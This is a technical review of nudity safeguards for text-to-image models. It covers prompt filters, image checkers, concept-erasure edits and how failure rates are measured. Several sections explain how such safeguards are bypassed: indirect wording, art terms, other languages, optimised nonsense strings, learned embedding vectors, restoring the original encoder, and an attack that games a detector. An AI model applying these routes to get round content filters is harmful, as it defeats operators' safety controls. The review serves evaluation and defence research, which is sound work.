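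A filter can instead work on embeddings. The simplest version measures how close the prompt's embedding is to that of a banned concept. This works badly because the rest of the sentence affects the embedding too. In Liu and colleagues' test, it scored 62.8% with CLIP embeddings even when the prompt contained the banned word. Their own filter adds a small trained layer on top of CLIP's text encoder. They trained the layer on pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the harmful part, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", to teach it to pick out that part. The filter scored 86.8% with the banned words and 82.8% with synonyms.

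This filter still needs a list of concepts. On a mixture of I2P prompts and ordinary captions, its accuracy was 70.1% with the full list and 56.1% with a tenth of it. That test counts every I2P prompt as unsafe, even though Schramowski and colleagues found that only 39% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from those prompts were inappropriate.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained a classifier on the embeddings that the image model receives. It raised false alarms on 4% to 7% of harmless prompts, depending on the image model, compared with 8% and 13% for two separate text classifiers. They attribute the lower rates to the text encoders, which are large language models that the image model already runs. But those encoders have billions of parameters and the separate classifiers have fewer than 300 million, so a separate classifier as large as the encoders might do as well.

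Even this kind of filter receives only the image model's input. A UCE-edited model and the original receive the same embedding for "nudity", so a filter that reads only the embedding gives the same result for both. Wang and colleagues' classifier also averages the vectors over the whole prompt, which could dilute a signal found in only one or two of them.

For image checkers, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) describes how the one supplied with Stable Diffusion works. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector $v$, and the checker compares it with 17 fixed vectors $c_i$, each of which stands for an unwanted concept and has its own threshold $\tau_i$. It blocks the picture if

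$$\cos(v,c_i)>\tau_i\quad\text{for at least one } i\in\{1,\dots,17\}$$

The checker has three further vectors for especially sensitive concepts, and if the picture is close to one of those, all 17 thresholds drop.

The developers computed the 17 vectors from short texts that they never published, so outsiders can't say exactly which concepts the checker covers. It can miss nudity that doesn't match any of those concepts closely enough. The checker also represents the whole picture as a single vector, so a small nude figure in a crowded scene may hardly affect the score. Since the checker never receives the prompt, it can't use the wording to judge an ambiguous image.

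### Wording that separates the two

A prompt can imply nudity through a situation or setting without naming it. The filter finds nothing explicit, but the image model has to determine how much clothing each person wears, and it follows what was common in similar training pictures. Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) warn in *CE-SDWV* that such prompts may escape filters, and that suppression methods tied to a fixed set of words also struggle with them. The experiments on leakage between words suggested that vectors for apparently unrelated words can also carry the concept of nudity.

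Art is another source of disagreement. Unclothed bodies are routine in writing about art, so it is reasonable for a text classifier to treat the vocabulary as harmless, but the image model learned that vocabulary from the paintings themselves. *Adversarial Nibbler* ranked single words by how strongly they were associated with sexually explicit pictures. Most of the top words were artists' names and general art terms, none of which refers to nudity or sex. A few prolific participants may have influenced the ranking, although the study limited how much the most active one could contribute. Brack and colleagues also found that certain artists' names led to nude figures. Medical language probably has the same effect, for the same reason. Whether a nude in the style of an old master counts as a failure depends on the service's rules.

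Ambiguous words cause filters to block harmless prompts and to allow some that produce sexual images. A word list that contains "breast" blocks a recipe for chicken breast. A text classifier may classify a word by its everyday sense while the image model draws a sexual one, either because that sense was common in the model's training captions or because a neighbouring word shifted the meaning, as "baseball" did with "bats". A filter may also handle the negation in "no nudity" correctly while the image model draws nudity.

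A prompt in another language can get past a filter when the image model's text encoder covers that language and the filter does not. This problem was probably limited in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned from English captions. Newer generators use multilingual language models as encoders, and an English word list won't match anything in a Chinese prompt. Wang and colleagues included both English and Chinese in their benchmark and in their system's list of banned concepts. Their main accuracy figures combine the two languages, so they don't show whether the classifier does equally well in each.

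Some strings look like nonsense to a person, but the text encoder turns them into meaningful vectors. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups showed that automated searches could find strings like these that got past safety measures, and developers of later filters began to test against them.

### Nudity that the prompt does not mention

People also get nude pictures without trying to evade anything. The usual evidence for this is I2P, a set of prompts, and what it can show depends on how Schramowski and colleagues collected it. They chose 26 search terms for seven kinds of inappropriate content and entered them into Lexica, a site that stores pictures made with Stable Diffusion together with their users' prompts. For each term, they took the prompts used to make the 250 best-matching pictures. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

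Real users wrote these prompts for their own purposes, and Schramowski and colleagues selected them because the pictures matched the search terms. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes them as "designed to elicit inappropriate content". Selecting prompts by their pictures makes unsafe output much more likely than from a random sample, but it also means that the text often contains nothing explicit. An automated scoring tool rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

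The 1.5% figure makes the prompts seem more innocent than they are. Toxicity tools mainly detect abusive language, and a polite request for a nude portrait isn't abusive. The word-list test is a better guide, and it suggests that about two-thirds of the prompts contain no word that Midjourney had banned. The share was lower among the sexual prompts because the list focuses on sexual terms. I2P also doesn't record what people wanted, so some may have hoped for nudity and described it indirectly.

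The experiment with country names is clearer evidence. Its neutral prompts contained nothing that a prompt filter should block, yet many of the pictures showed nudity.

The likely cause is how often certain words accompany nude pictures in the training data. Suppose 5% of the training pictures show nudity, and a harmless word appears in the captions of 2% of those pictures but only 0.1% of the rest. Nude pictures captioned with that word then make up $0.05\times0.02=0.001$ of the collection, and other pictures captioned with it make up $0.95\times0.001=0.00095$. A model that faithfully reproduced these proportions would draw a nude for this word about half the time, although only 5% of the training pictures show nudity.

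Guidance makes this worse, because it raises the caption rates to the power of the guidance scale. At a scale of 2 they enter squared:

$$\frac{0.05\times0.02^2}{0.05\times0.02^2+0.95\times0.001^2}\approx0.95$$

The share of nude images rises from about half to 95%. Real samplers follow the formula only approximately, but the calculation shows how an association that nobody wrote into the prompt can dominate the picture.

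The link between Japan and nudity, which appeared in both the training data and the pictures, fits this explanation. Brack and colleagues found that combining harmless adjectives of praise with ordinary words for the body reliably produced pictures of nude women, and that prompts about Asian women were especially likely to produce sexualised pictures. Steering weakens such associations without removing them. Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting reduced the average share of nude pictures in the country test from 35% to about 9%, but the countries with the most nudity before steering still tended to have the most afterwards (rank correlation 0.52).

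### Whether layers catch each other's misses

Defenders of filters can reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Wording that misleads a prompt filter does not directly help against an image checker. Wang and colleagues tested a text classifier combined with an image checker on their own benchmark of pornographic, gory and copyright-related prompts, mixed with harmless ones. Without any filter, 44% to 57% of requests had a safe outcome, depending on the image model. With both layers, 97% to 99% did, counting blocked requests as safe. By these figures, only 2% to 7% of the unsafe pictures got through.

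That is a strong result, but the conditions were favourable because the image checker had been trained on pictures from the same kind of prompts as the test. The two layers also interfered with 9% to 11% of harmless requests. The text classifier was probably responsible for most of this, since a request has to pass both layers and that classifier flagged 8% of harmless prompts on its own.

*Adversarial Nibbler* is a harder test because participants deliberately looked for prompts that seem safe. Its image classifiers still flagged 86% of the pictures that raters judged unsafe. Among prompts that the raters considered unsafe but the text classifiers had passed, the raters judged 87% of the pictures unsafe and the image classifiers flagged 77%. Where the text classifiers had flagged the prompt, the figures were 73% and 58%, a wider gap. These totals could hide errors that cancel out, but they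 don't suggest that the text and image classifiers tend to miss the same cases.

More nude pictures get through if the prompt filter and the image checker tend to fail on the same prompts. In an invented example, 1,000 prompts would each produce a nude picture, the filter passes 200 of them, and the checker would miss 10% of the 1,000 pictures. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 20 pictures get through. But if the checker would miss 80 of the 200 pictures whose prompts pass the filter and only 20 of the other 800, its overall miss rate is still 10% and 80 pictures get through. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases.

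The prompt filter and the image checker could plausibly both miss painted nudes if the filter treats art terms as harmless and the checker was trained mostly on photographs. If both depend on CLIP, a concept that CLIP represents poorly might get past both a filter that uses its text embeddings and a checker that uses its image embeddings. Developers may also label the training data for both under one set of rules, in which case neither is trained to catch what the rules leave out.

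There is some evidence of such cases among ordinary users' prompts. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's image checker missed harmful pictures made from prompts shared on Lexica, and that some of those prompts are in I2P. Midjourney's word list would have passed about two-thirds of I2P, so some of these pictures would probably have got past both the word list and the image checker.

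The argument for layers applies only to hosted services. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of an open model can disable its filters.

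## How nudity failures are counted

A reported failure rate depends on both the model and how the researchers counted failures. They decide which pictures count as nudity, which prompts to run, how many pictures to make from each prompt and what to divide the failures by. They usually use a program to classify the pictures because there are thousands to sort. A common choice is NudeNet, a freely available neural network that locates body parts in a picture, labels each one and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. Every exposed part that scores above a set threshold counts as one detection.

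### Feet, bellies and armpits

The 646 exposed body parts reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, the benchmark of real users' prompts, are NudeNet detections. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the total down by body part, and it includes 171 bellies, 129 armpits and 42 feet. These 342 detections are more than half of the total, and few people would call any of them nudity. The third column of this table leaves them out, and the fourth also leaves out male chests. The earlier sections called the detections in the fourth column explicit detections.

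| Model | All detections | Without feet, bellies and armpits | Also without male chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 258 |
| UCE | 186 | 75 | 56 |
| ESD | 121 | 33 | 25 |
| Concept ablation | 95 | 30 | 21 |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | 12 |
| SPM | 56 | 18 | 18 |

The narrower definition makes the edits look more effective. ESD removes 81% of all detections but 89% of those in the third column, while UCE removes 71% and 75%, respectively. Nearly three-quarters of NudeNet's remaining detections after ESD were feet, bellies and armpits.

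The definition can also change which method looks best. SPM, which adds a small adapter to the model, beats RECE on the full count, ties with it in the third column and loses to it in the fourth. The counts are so small that the order depends on a few detections.

These columns all count detections, not pictures. A single nude figure can produce several detections and a crowd can produce dozens, so 304 detections from 4,703 prompts doesn't mean that 6% of the pictures were nude. The table is also not independent evidence, because it probably repeats the counts of Gong and colleagues. The figures are identical wherever the two overlap.

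### Two totals for the same model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, also ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted NudeNet detections. They found 1,234, almost twice as many. Excluding feet, bellies and armpits from both counts still leaves 573 detections compared with 304, so the choice of body parts doesn't explain the gap.

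Luck with the seeds is an unlikely explanation too. Over 4,703 pictures it should mostly average out, unless all of them started from the same noise. (Chen and colleagues say that they used a fixed random seed, which leaves that possibility open.)

The increase is also uneven. Compared with Shi and colleagues' table, there are 3.1 times as many feet, 2.6 times as many armpits and 2.1 times as many female breasts, but only 1.2 times as many bellies. More naked people in the pictures should have raised the counts more evenly, so a different version or threshold of NudeNet seems more likely. The cause remains unknown because Chen and colleagues report neither the version nor the threshold they used.

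Other results suggest that 646 is at the low end. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues reported 796 flagged pictures for the same model and prompts, which means at least 796 detections, since every flagged picture contains at least one. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *TEA* that their edit of the text encoder left 8 detections on I2P and removed more than 99% of the original ones. If both figures are right, the original model had more than 800 detections.

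Comparisons between methods can also differ from table to table, not just the totals. With feet, bellies and armpits excluded, UCE removes 75% of the detections in both tables, but ESD removes 89% in one and 75% in the other, where it ties with UCE at 143 detections. Chen and colleagues trained their own copy of ESD, so the edited models may differ as well as the counting. In their table, the body-part counts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 add up to 372, but the printed total is 317.

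### Counting too many

Farashah and colleagues ran the unedited FLUX.1-dev on three sets of adversarial prompts, written or generated to get past safety measures. They judged the resulting pictures with both NudeNet and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that other researchers had trained to assess safety. LlavaGuard rates a whole picture as safe or unsafe and assigns it one of nine categories. They counted a failure when LlavaGuard rated a picture unsafe because of sexual content or nudity.

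| Prompt set | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67.9% | 11.5% |
| B | 72.2% | 46.8% |
| C | 58.7% | 20.7% |

On set A, one detector gives a failure rate nearly six times as high as the other does for the same pictures. Part of the gap may come from the threshold, which was 0.45 for set A and 0.6 for the other two sets, because a lower threshold includes more doubtful detections.

Farashah and colleagues attribute most of the difference to NudeNet. They show pictures of clothed people that it counted as failures after their edit, with detections on shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. They suggest that FLUX's pictures may set off a body-part detector more easily because FLUX draws skin in more realistic detail than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, also found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion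 1.4, so they built their own evaluator on LlavaGuard.

This is good evidence that NudeNet raises false alarms, but it doesn't show that 11.5% is correct. Farashah and colleagues had no human labels for these pictures, so the table shows only how much the two programs' results differ. LlavaGuard may be missing some nudity. Both groups also propose their own erasure methods, which appear to fail less often when a more lenient classifier is used to count failures.

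The choice of judge also affects how well an edit seems to work. On set B, the edited text encoders cut the failure rate by a third according to NudeNet (72.2% to 48.1%) and by about two-thirds according to LlavaGuard (46.8% to 16.5%).

### Counting too few

Human labels point to the opposite problem on commercial systems. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company White Circle, collected labels for about 1,300 generated pictures in several categories, including nudity and violence. Annotators rated each picture as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as failures.

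The study then compared the labels with the verdicts of several programs, using two standard measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of explicit pictures that the program flags, $FP$ the number of other pictures that it flags, and $FN$ the number of explicit pictures that it misses. Precision is therefore the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of explicit pictures that the program finds. These are the results for nudity, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, following written criteria from the White Circle team:

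| Image system | NudeNet precision | NudeNet recall | Gemini precision | Gemini recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

NudeNet missed between 76% and 95% of the pictures that people had labelled explicit. Dividing a detector's recall by its precision gives the number of pictures it flags for each explicit picture in the test set. For DALL·E 3, NudeNet had a recall of 0.08 and a precision of 0.67, which gives a ratio of 0.12. In a test set with 100 explicit pictures, it would flag about 12 pictures, of which 8 would be explicit. InternVL2, a vision-language model that earlier studies had used as a judge, had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.35 on the same system, so it would flag about 226 pictures in the same test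 set.

Gemini would count about 104 explicit pictures, which is almost exactly right, but only because its mistakes nearly cancel out. It would miss 30 explicit pictures and wrongly flag 34 others, so about a third of the pictures it flags would not be explicit.

The annotators who labelled the pictures were members of the research team, and they agreed only moderately on nudity, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison also favours Gemini. The team revised its criteria after looking at mistakes in pilot runs and used human labels to help choose Gemini's threshold, while the other programs kept the thresholds from earlier papers. A lower threshold would probably have raised NudeNet's recall. Still, people had put the missed pictures in the most serious of three groups, so borderline cases can't easily explain a recall of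 0.05 to 0.24.

### How one detector can do both

NudeNet checks images for a list of body parts, which are only a rough sign of what people mean by nudity. It can flag a clothed person's bare midriff and miss a nude figure whose pose, scale or style makes the listed parts hard to recognise.

Whether a detector raises more false alarms or misses more nudity depends on where the pictures come from. An open model's output includes many lightly dressed people who can trigger false alarms. On a commercial service, an image checker has usually removed the obvious nudes already, so the remaining nudity is likely to be harder than average for another detector to catch.

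Even a detector with constant error rates can err in both directions, because the result depends on how common nudity is. Let $p$ be the true share of nude pictures, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ the share of harmless pictures that it flags by mistake. The share of pictures it flags is

$$q = p\,r+(1-p)\,f$$

Suppose that $r$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.05 (both invented). If half of the pictures show nudity, the detector flags 42.5% of all the pictures, which is below the true share. If 1% show nudity, it flags 5.75%, nearly six times the true share, and 86% of those flags are false alarms.

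False detections matter most for methods that work well. Once an edit has made nudity rare, most of the remaining detections may be mistakes, so a comparison between two strong edits may mainly show which edited model generates more bare shoulders.

A detector also becomes less reliable when someone optimises against it. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran an earlier automated attack that used NudeNet's output as its reward. By NudeNet's count, 17 of 33 prompts (52%) succeeded. The team then rescored the run with Gemini and found violations in only 3 of 990 requests. The attack had apparently learned to produce pictures that NudeNet flags, most of which weren't violations.

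### What to divide by

The two figures in the last example also have different denominators. The 52% is a share of prompts, while 3 out of 990, or 0.3%, is a share of requests. If both figures cover the same 33 prompts, the three pictures came from at most three of them, so the fair comparison is between 52% and at most 9%. The detector still makes a large difference, but a much smaller one than the gap between 52% and 0.3%.

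Papers on deliberate bypasses usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced prohibited content, but the definition of an attempt varies. Kharlapenko and colleagues make three pictures per prompt and count the prompt as a success if any of the three contains prohibited content. Others count each picture separately. In another run that the White Circle team rescored, 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) succeeded, but only 2.9% of the pictures did.

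Blocked requests add a further choice. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts to a service and asks for four pictures from each. The service blocks 60 prompts and draws the other 160 pictures, 10 of which are nude, spread over 6 prompts. All of these failure rates are correct:

| Failures | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pictures | 400 pictures requested | 2.5% |
| 6 prompts | 100 prompts sent | 6% |
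| 10 pictures | 160 pictures drawn | 6.25% |
| 6 prompts | 40 prompts accepted | 15% |

The first two describe the whole service, filters included. The last two say more about the image model behind the filters.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the arithmetic. In Farashah and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 45.6% of the time against ESD and 75.5% of the time against UCE. Another set succeeded slightly less often against UCE (21.5%) than against ESD (26.2%), so an evaluator could make either method look better by choosing which prompts to use.

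Results may not be comparable even when two papers use a prompt set with the same name. On one such set, Farashah and colleagues report a success rate of 33.1% against UCE, while Shi and colleagues report 80.2%. An automated tool generates the prompts in that set, so the two groups may have used different prompts. They may also have used different detector settings.

### One seed or twenty

Most of the I2P results rest on one picture per prompt. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested how many failures this misses. They took 200 prompts from the nudity part of a benchmark and ran each one with the benchmark's fixed seed, then with 20 random seeds. They judged the pictures with Open-NSFW2, a classifier that scores the whole picture, and counted a score above 0.5 as a failure. They did not use NudeNet as the judge because their own erasure method uses it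 during training.

The last column of this table gives the share of pictures that failed with other seeds, counting only prompts that had passed with the fixed seed. Forget-Me-Not and SalUn are two other erasure methods.

| Model | Fixed seed, 200 pictures | 20 seeds, 4,000 pictures | Other seeds, prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
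| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

For most models, the failure rate per picture barely changes with other seeds, so one seed gave a reasonable estimate of the average. But a prompt that passes with one seed can still fail with another. After ESD, 172 of the 200 prompts passed with the first seed, and 7% of the pictures made from those prompts with other seeds failed.

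Komaei Koma and colleagues call this a "safety illusion" and stress that nudity returned in up to 55% of pictures. The 55% figure comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had already failed on 152 of the 200 prompts. The unedited model scores 70% on the same measure. When the outcome is partly random, some prompts that pass once will fail later. The last column is therefore a good reason to test each prompt more than once, but it is weaker evidence that erasure has a special defect.

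As with the probe that kept the best of 24 pictures, a small failure rate per picture adds up for a user who keeps trying. If a prompt produces nudity in 2% of pictures and the seeds are independent, the chance of at least one nude picture in 20 tries is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{20}\approx 1-0.67=0.33$$

After 100 tries it is about 87%.

The 33% applies to a prompt whose own failure rate is 2%. If 2% is only the average over many prompts, the share of prompts that fail at least once in 20 tries is usually lower, because the failures cluster in some of the prompts. For example, if one prompt in ten fails 20% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 2%, but only about 10% of the prompts produce a nude picture in 20 tries.

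ESD's results show this kind of clustering. If both of its multi-seed figures come from the same 20 seeds, the 28 prompts that failed with the fixed seed failed in roughly half of their pictures, compared with 7% for the other prompts. Testing several seeds per prompt is necessary to tell whether failures come from a few bad prompts or from a small risk across all of them.

If a test finds no failures in 200 independent pictures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 20 tries with the same prompt would have about a one-in-four chance of producing nudity at least once.

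### What a comparable test must state

For another group to compare its results with a published failure rate, the publication has to give at least the following:

- The exact image model and edit, including whether the researchers trained the edited model themselves, and the sampler, number of steps and guidance scale.
- The prompts, or a fixed public version of them, and how someone selected them.
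- The number of pictures per prompt, the seeds, and whether every model received the same ones.
- The definition of a failure. This covers which body parts count, whether male chests do, and what happens to paintings, statues and partly covered figures.
- The detector's name, version and threshold, and whether anyone used the same detector to train the model or to find the prompts.
- The detector's precision and recall on a random sample of pictures from each model under test, with the number of pictures, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed. Error rates measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not hold for FLUX or a commercial service.
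- The numerator and denominator as whole numbers, for pictures and for prompts, with blocked requests listed separately.
- The result for the unedited model under identical conditions, and a margin of error for both.

Komaei Koma and colleagues' result for ESD meets much of this standard. Of 4,000 pictures made from 200 prompts with 20 seeds each, 510 scored above 0.5 on Open-NSFW2, compared with 3,408 for the original model. They also had people rate 2,000 pictures per method and report that the ratings agreed closely with the classifier. By contrast, a bare claim that an edit "reduces nudity by 90%" could refer to body parts, pictures or prompts, and a different detector could give a different number.

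## Defences built to close the gap, and what they cost

Newer defences try to cover the inputs that a single-word edit misses. Some search for those inputs and erase them too. Others change the text encoder, or train the image model on pictures. Their developers often report attack success rates close to zero. Such a rate is stronger evidence if the attack was adaptive, meaning the attacker searched for new inputs against the defended model, than if the testers reused a fixed set of prompts.

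### Erasing what a search still finds

RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, begins with a UCE edit. It then computes a vector that still makes the edited model produce nudity and applies the UCE edit to that vector. For nudity, it runs three rounds of these two steps. The procedure takes about three seconds because both steps have exact solutions.

Erasing the new vectors directly made the model bad at generating unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues therefore designed RECE to find a vector close to zero. They prove that erasing a vector of exactly zero would change nothing, so erasing a small one should do little damage. But a smaller vector also makes the edit weaker. In the simplified UCE formula with one edited vector and $\lambda_2$ at 0.1, a vector of length 1 loses 91% of its old effect, but one of length 0.3 loses only 47%.

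On the I2P prompts, which were not tailored to the defence, RECE's extra rounds removed most of the explicit NudeNet detections that remained after UCE. But each round protects only against the vector found in that round, and RECE edits only the key and value matrices. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a newly learned vector still recovered the erased object more often than not.

STEREO searches more widely, alternating between looking for tokens that bring the concept back and training the model to erase what they produce. This makes other inputs of the same kind much harder to find. But it searches only text inputs, so it gives the developer no examples of nudity that returns by another route, such as a half-finished picture from the original model.

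### Moving the text encoder's output

A developer can instead change the encoder so that many different requests for nudity produce harmless vectors. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) proposed one such method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES). DES uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the dataset that Liu and colleagues built for their prompt filter.

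For each unsafe prompt, DES first finds the safe prompt whose embedding is least similar to it. It then subtracts some of the "nudity" direction to get a target:

$$t_i=s_i^*-\kappa\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

Here $s_i^*$ is the embedding of the chosen safe prompt, $n$ is the embedding of "nudity", and $\kappa$ sets how much to subtract. The method includes this subtraction because even the chosen safe embeddings pointed slightly towards nudity.

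Training then moves the embedding of each unsafe prompt towards its target and the embedding of "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt. Another loss term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were. Because the target is the most dissimilar safe prompt, the picture may have nothing to do with the request. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an unsafe prompt produced a painting of a fox.

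DES trains on ordinary sentences, but it also affects adversarial prompts. Before training, the embeddings of adversarial prompts pointed partly towards "nudity", and afterwards they pointed partly away from it. Ahn and Jung take this as a sign that both kinds of prompt occupy the same region of the embedding space, which would explain why DES covers wordings it never trained on.

The headline attack success rate for DES on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 0.52%, compared with 78.0% for the original model. Both figures are averages over four fixed sets of adversarial prompts, with NudeNet used to detect nudity. Against four adaptive attacks, also measured with NudeNet, the average for DES rose to 6.47%, and the most successful attack reached 18.3%. The 6.47% average is still far below the original model's 75.7%, but it is about twelve times the headline figure.

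The result for FLUX.1 is less certain. The paper's abstract gives 9.47%, while the four results in its table average 8.86%. These also come from NudeNet and fixed prompts. Farashah and colleagues later tested DES on FLUX.1-dev, using NudeNet and three of the same four named prompt sets. They found an average of 31.8%, compared with Ahn and Jung's 9.1% for those three sets.

Most of the gap comes from one set of prompts, on which DES failed 11.2% of the time in the first study and 65.8% in the second. These percentages fit a set of 107 prompts in the first study and 79 in the second, so the studies probably used different sets with the same name. NudeNet also wrongly flagged many of FLUX's pictures, so neither average is a reliable estimate of how often DES fails on FLUX.

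### Making two kinds of prompt indistinguishable

TEA, Farashah and colleagues' own method, also retrains the encoder but is meant to keep the rest of the scene. A language model wrote 50 prompts that describe nudity and, for each, five similar prompts without it. For instance, a nude dancer becomes a dancer in a leotard.

A small network called a discriminator then learns to identify which kind of prompt a single token's vector came from. The encoder trains against it, changing the vectors of the nudity prompts until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them from those of the harmless prompts. A second loss keeps the harmless prompts' vectors close to their original values. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, training takes about five seconds.

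The justification is an inequality:

$$R_{\text{nude}}\le R_{\text{safe}}+\tfrac12\,d,\qquad d=2\max_{h}\big|\Pr_{\text{safe}}(h=1)-\Pr_{\text{nude}}(h=1)\big|$$

$R_{\text{nude}}$ is the chance that a prompt about nudity produces a nude picture, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the same chance for the harmless prompts. The distance $d$ depends on how well the best available classifier $h$ separates the embeddings of the two groups. If that classifier flags 60% of the nudity prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, $d$ is 0.2, and the nudity prompts can produce nude pictures at most 10 percentage points more often than the harmless ones.

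The inequality is sound, but it does not guarantee the result for a user's next prompt. It applies to prompts from the same distribution as the nudity prompts, and training uses only 50 nudity prompts. It also holds only if the set of classifiers includes one that predicts exactly how the image model will respond. A discriminator that examines one token at a time may miss differences that the image model can use.

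Earlier research on leakage between words used only harmless subjects, but one of TEA's experiments tested it with nudity. Farashah and colleagues retrained TEA so that it aligned only the tokens that name or describe nudity. On one set of adversarial prompts, the success rate measured with NudeNet was then 28.3%, compared with 1.2% when TEA aligned every token except padding. The rates were 7.0% and 2.2% on a second set, and 0% in both cases on a third. In at least some prompts, the surrounding words evidently carry enough of the concept to affect the success rate.

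TEA and DES performed almost equally on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with average attack success rates of 1.14% and 1.18% over the three fixed sets. The difference was larger on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the rates were 7.5% for TEA, 24.9% for DES and 42.8% for the original model. All of these tests used NudeNet to detect nudity. Adaptive attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded less often against TEA than against the other methods compared.

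Farashah and colleagues also put encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev without further training. The average failure rate on the fixed prompts fell from 66.2% to 24.5% when judged by NudeNet, and from 26.3% to 5.9% when judged by LlavaGuard.

This ability to swap encoders is also the method's main weakness. TEA and DES both leave the image model unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can restore the original system by putting the original encoder back. This follows without an experiment, because the image model's behaviour depends only on the vectors it receives and the starting noise. A changed encoder therefore protects a hosted service much better than a downloadable model.

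### Training on clothed counterparts

VisualErase, from Xiang and colleagues, changes the image model and uses pictures to define the result. For nudity, the researchers used an image editor to put clothes on the people in 109 nude pictures. They kept the original pixels outside the edited area, so the original and edited pictures show the same person, pose and scene.

The method then trains the model to turn a noisy version of the nude picture into the clothed one. Let $z$ be the latent of the nude picture and $z'$ that of its clothed counterpart. The noisy latent is $z_t=a_tz+b_t\epsilon$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise. For the denoised result to be $z'$, the noise estimate has to be

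$$\epsilon^*=\frac{z_t-a_tz'}{b_t}=\epsilon+\frac{a_t}{b_t}\,(z-z')$$

The first term on the right is the noise actually present, which is the usual training target. The second term is zero wherever the two latents agree, so the model has to learn something new mainly in the areas where clothing is added.

VisualErase applies this target with both the picture's own prompt and an empty one. The empty prompt matters because a model trained only with non-empty prompts may avoid the concept without becoming any less able to draw it. A separate loss keeps the model's estimates for the clothed pictures close to the original model's.

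Xiang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Van Gogh's style. One test used no text. It worked backwards from a picture to a starting noise, much as Rusanovsky and colleagues did, and then checked whether the model could regenerate the concept. A style classifier recognised Van Gogh in 66% of cases after training with prompts only, 2% after training with the empty prompt only, and 0% after training with both. When the full method changed only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which are the ones UCE edits, the rate was still 46%. This supports the view that much of a concept is stored elsewhere.

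For nudity, an evaluator built on LlavaGuard judged the pictures. The "prompt attacks" column gives the result for the most successful of five attacks that use altered prompts, only some of which need access to the defended model. The tests in the last two columns are adaptive because they work through the edited model itself. AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompt attacks, highest | Learned vector | No text |
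|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.6% | 70.5% | 3.5% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 2.5% | 20.0% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 41.5% |
| RECE | 0.8% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 0.7% | 49.3% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

STEREO resists prompts and learned vectors almost completely, but without text it does no better than the original model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 118 pictures, so the five-point difference between them is only six pictures. AdvUnlearn's result without text is as expected, because the method doesn't change the image model.

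The learned-vector column needs more caution. Strangely, the attack succeeded far less often on the original model, which readily generates nudity, than on the ESD model. Ahn and Jung's version of the same attack succeeded against AdvUnlearn only 6% of the time, compared with 49% here. Their use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and NudeNet may explain part of the difference, and the success of an adaptive attack also depends on how well the attacker runs it.

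VisualErase's score of zero without text is the strongest result in the table, but the same group developed the probe and the defence, and the defence's training with an empty prompt on noisy nude pictures closely resembles the probe. As with gradient ascent, the model may have become unusually bad at this one task. In some pictures it also blurred the body instead of adding clothes, and the evaluator counts only recognisable explicit nudity. A blur does prevent explicit output, but it is weaker evidence than clothes that the model can no longer represent a naked body.

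### Why newer models need different edits

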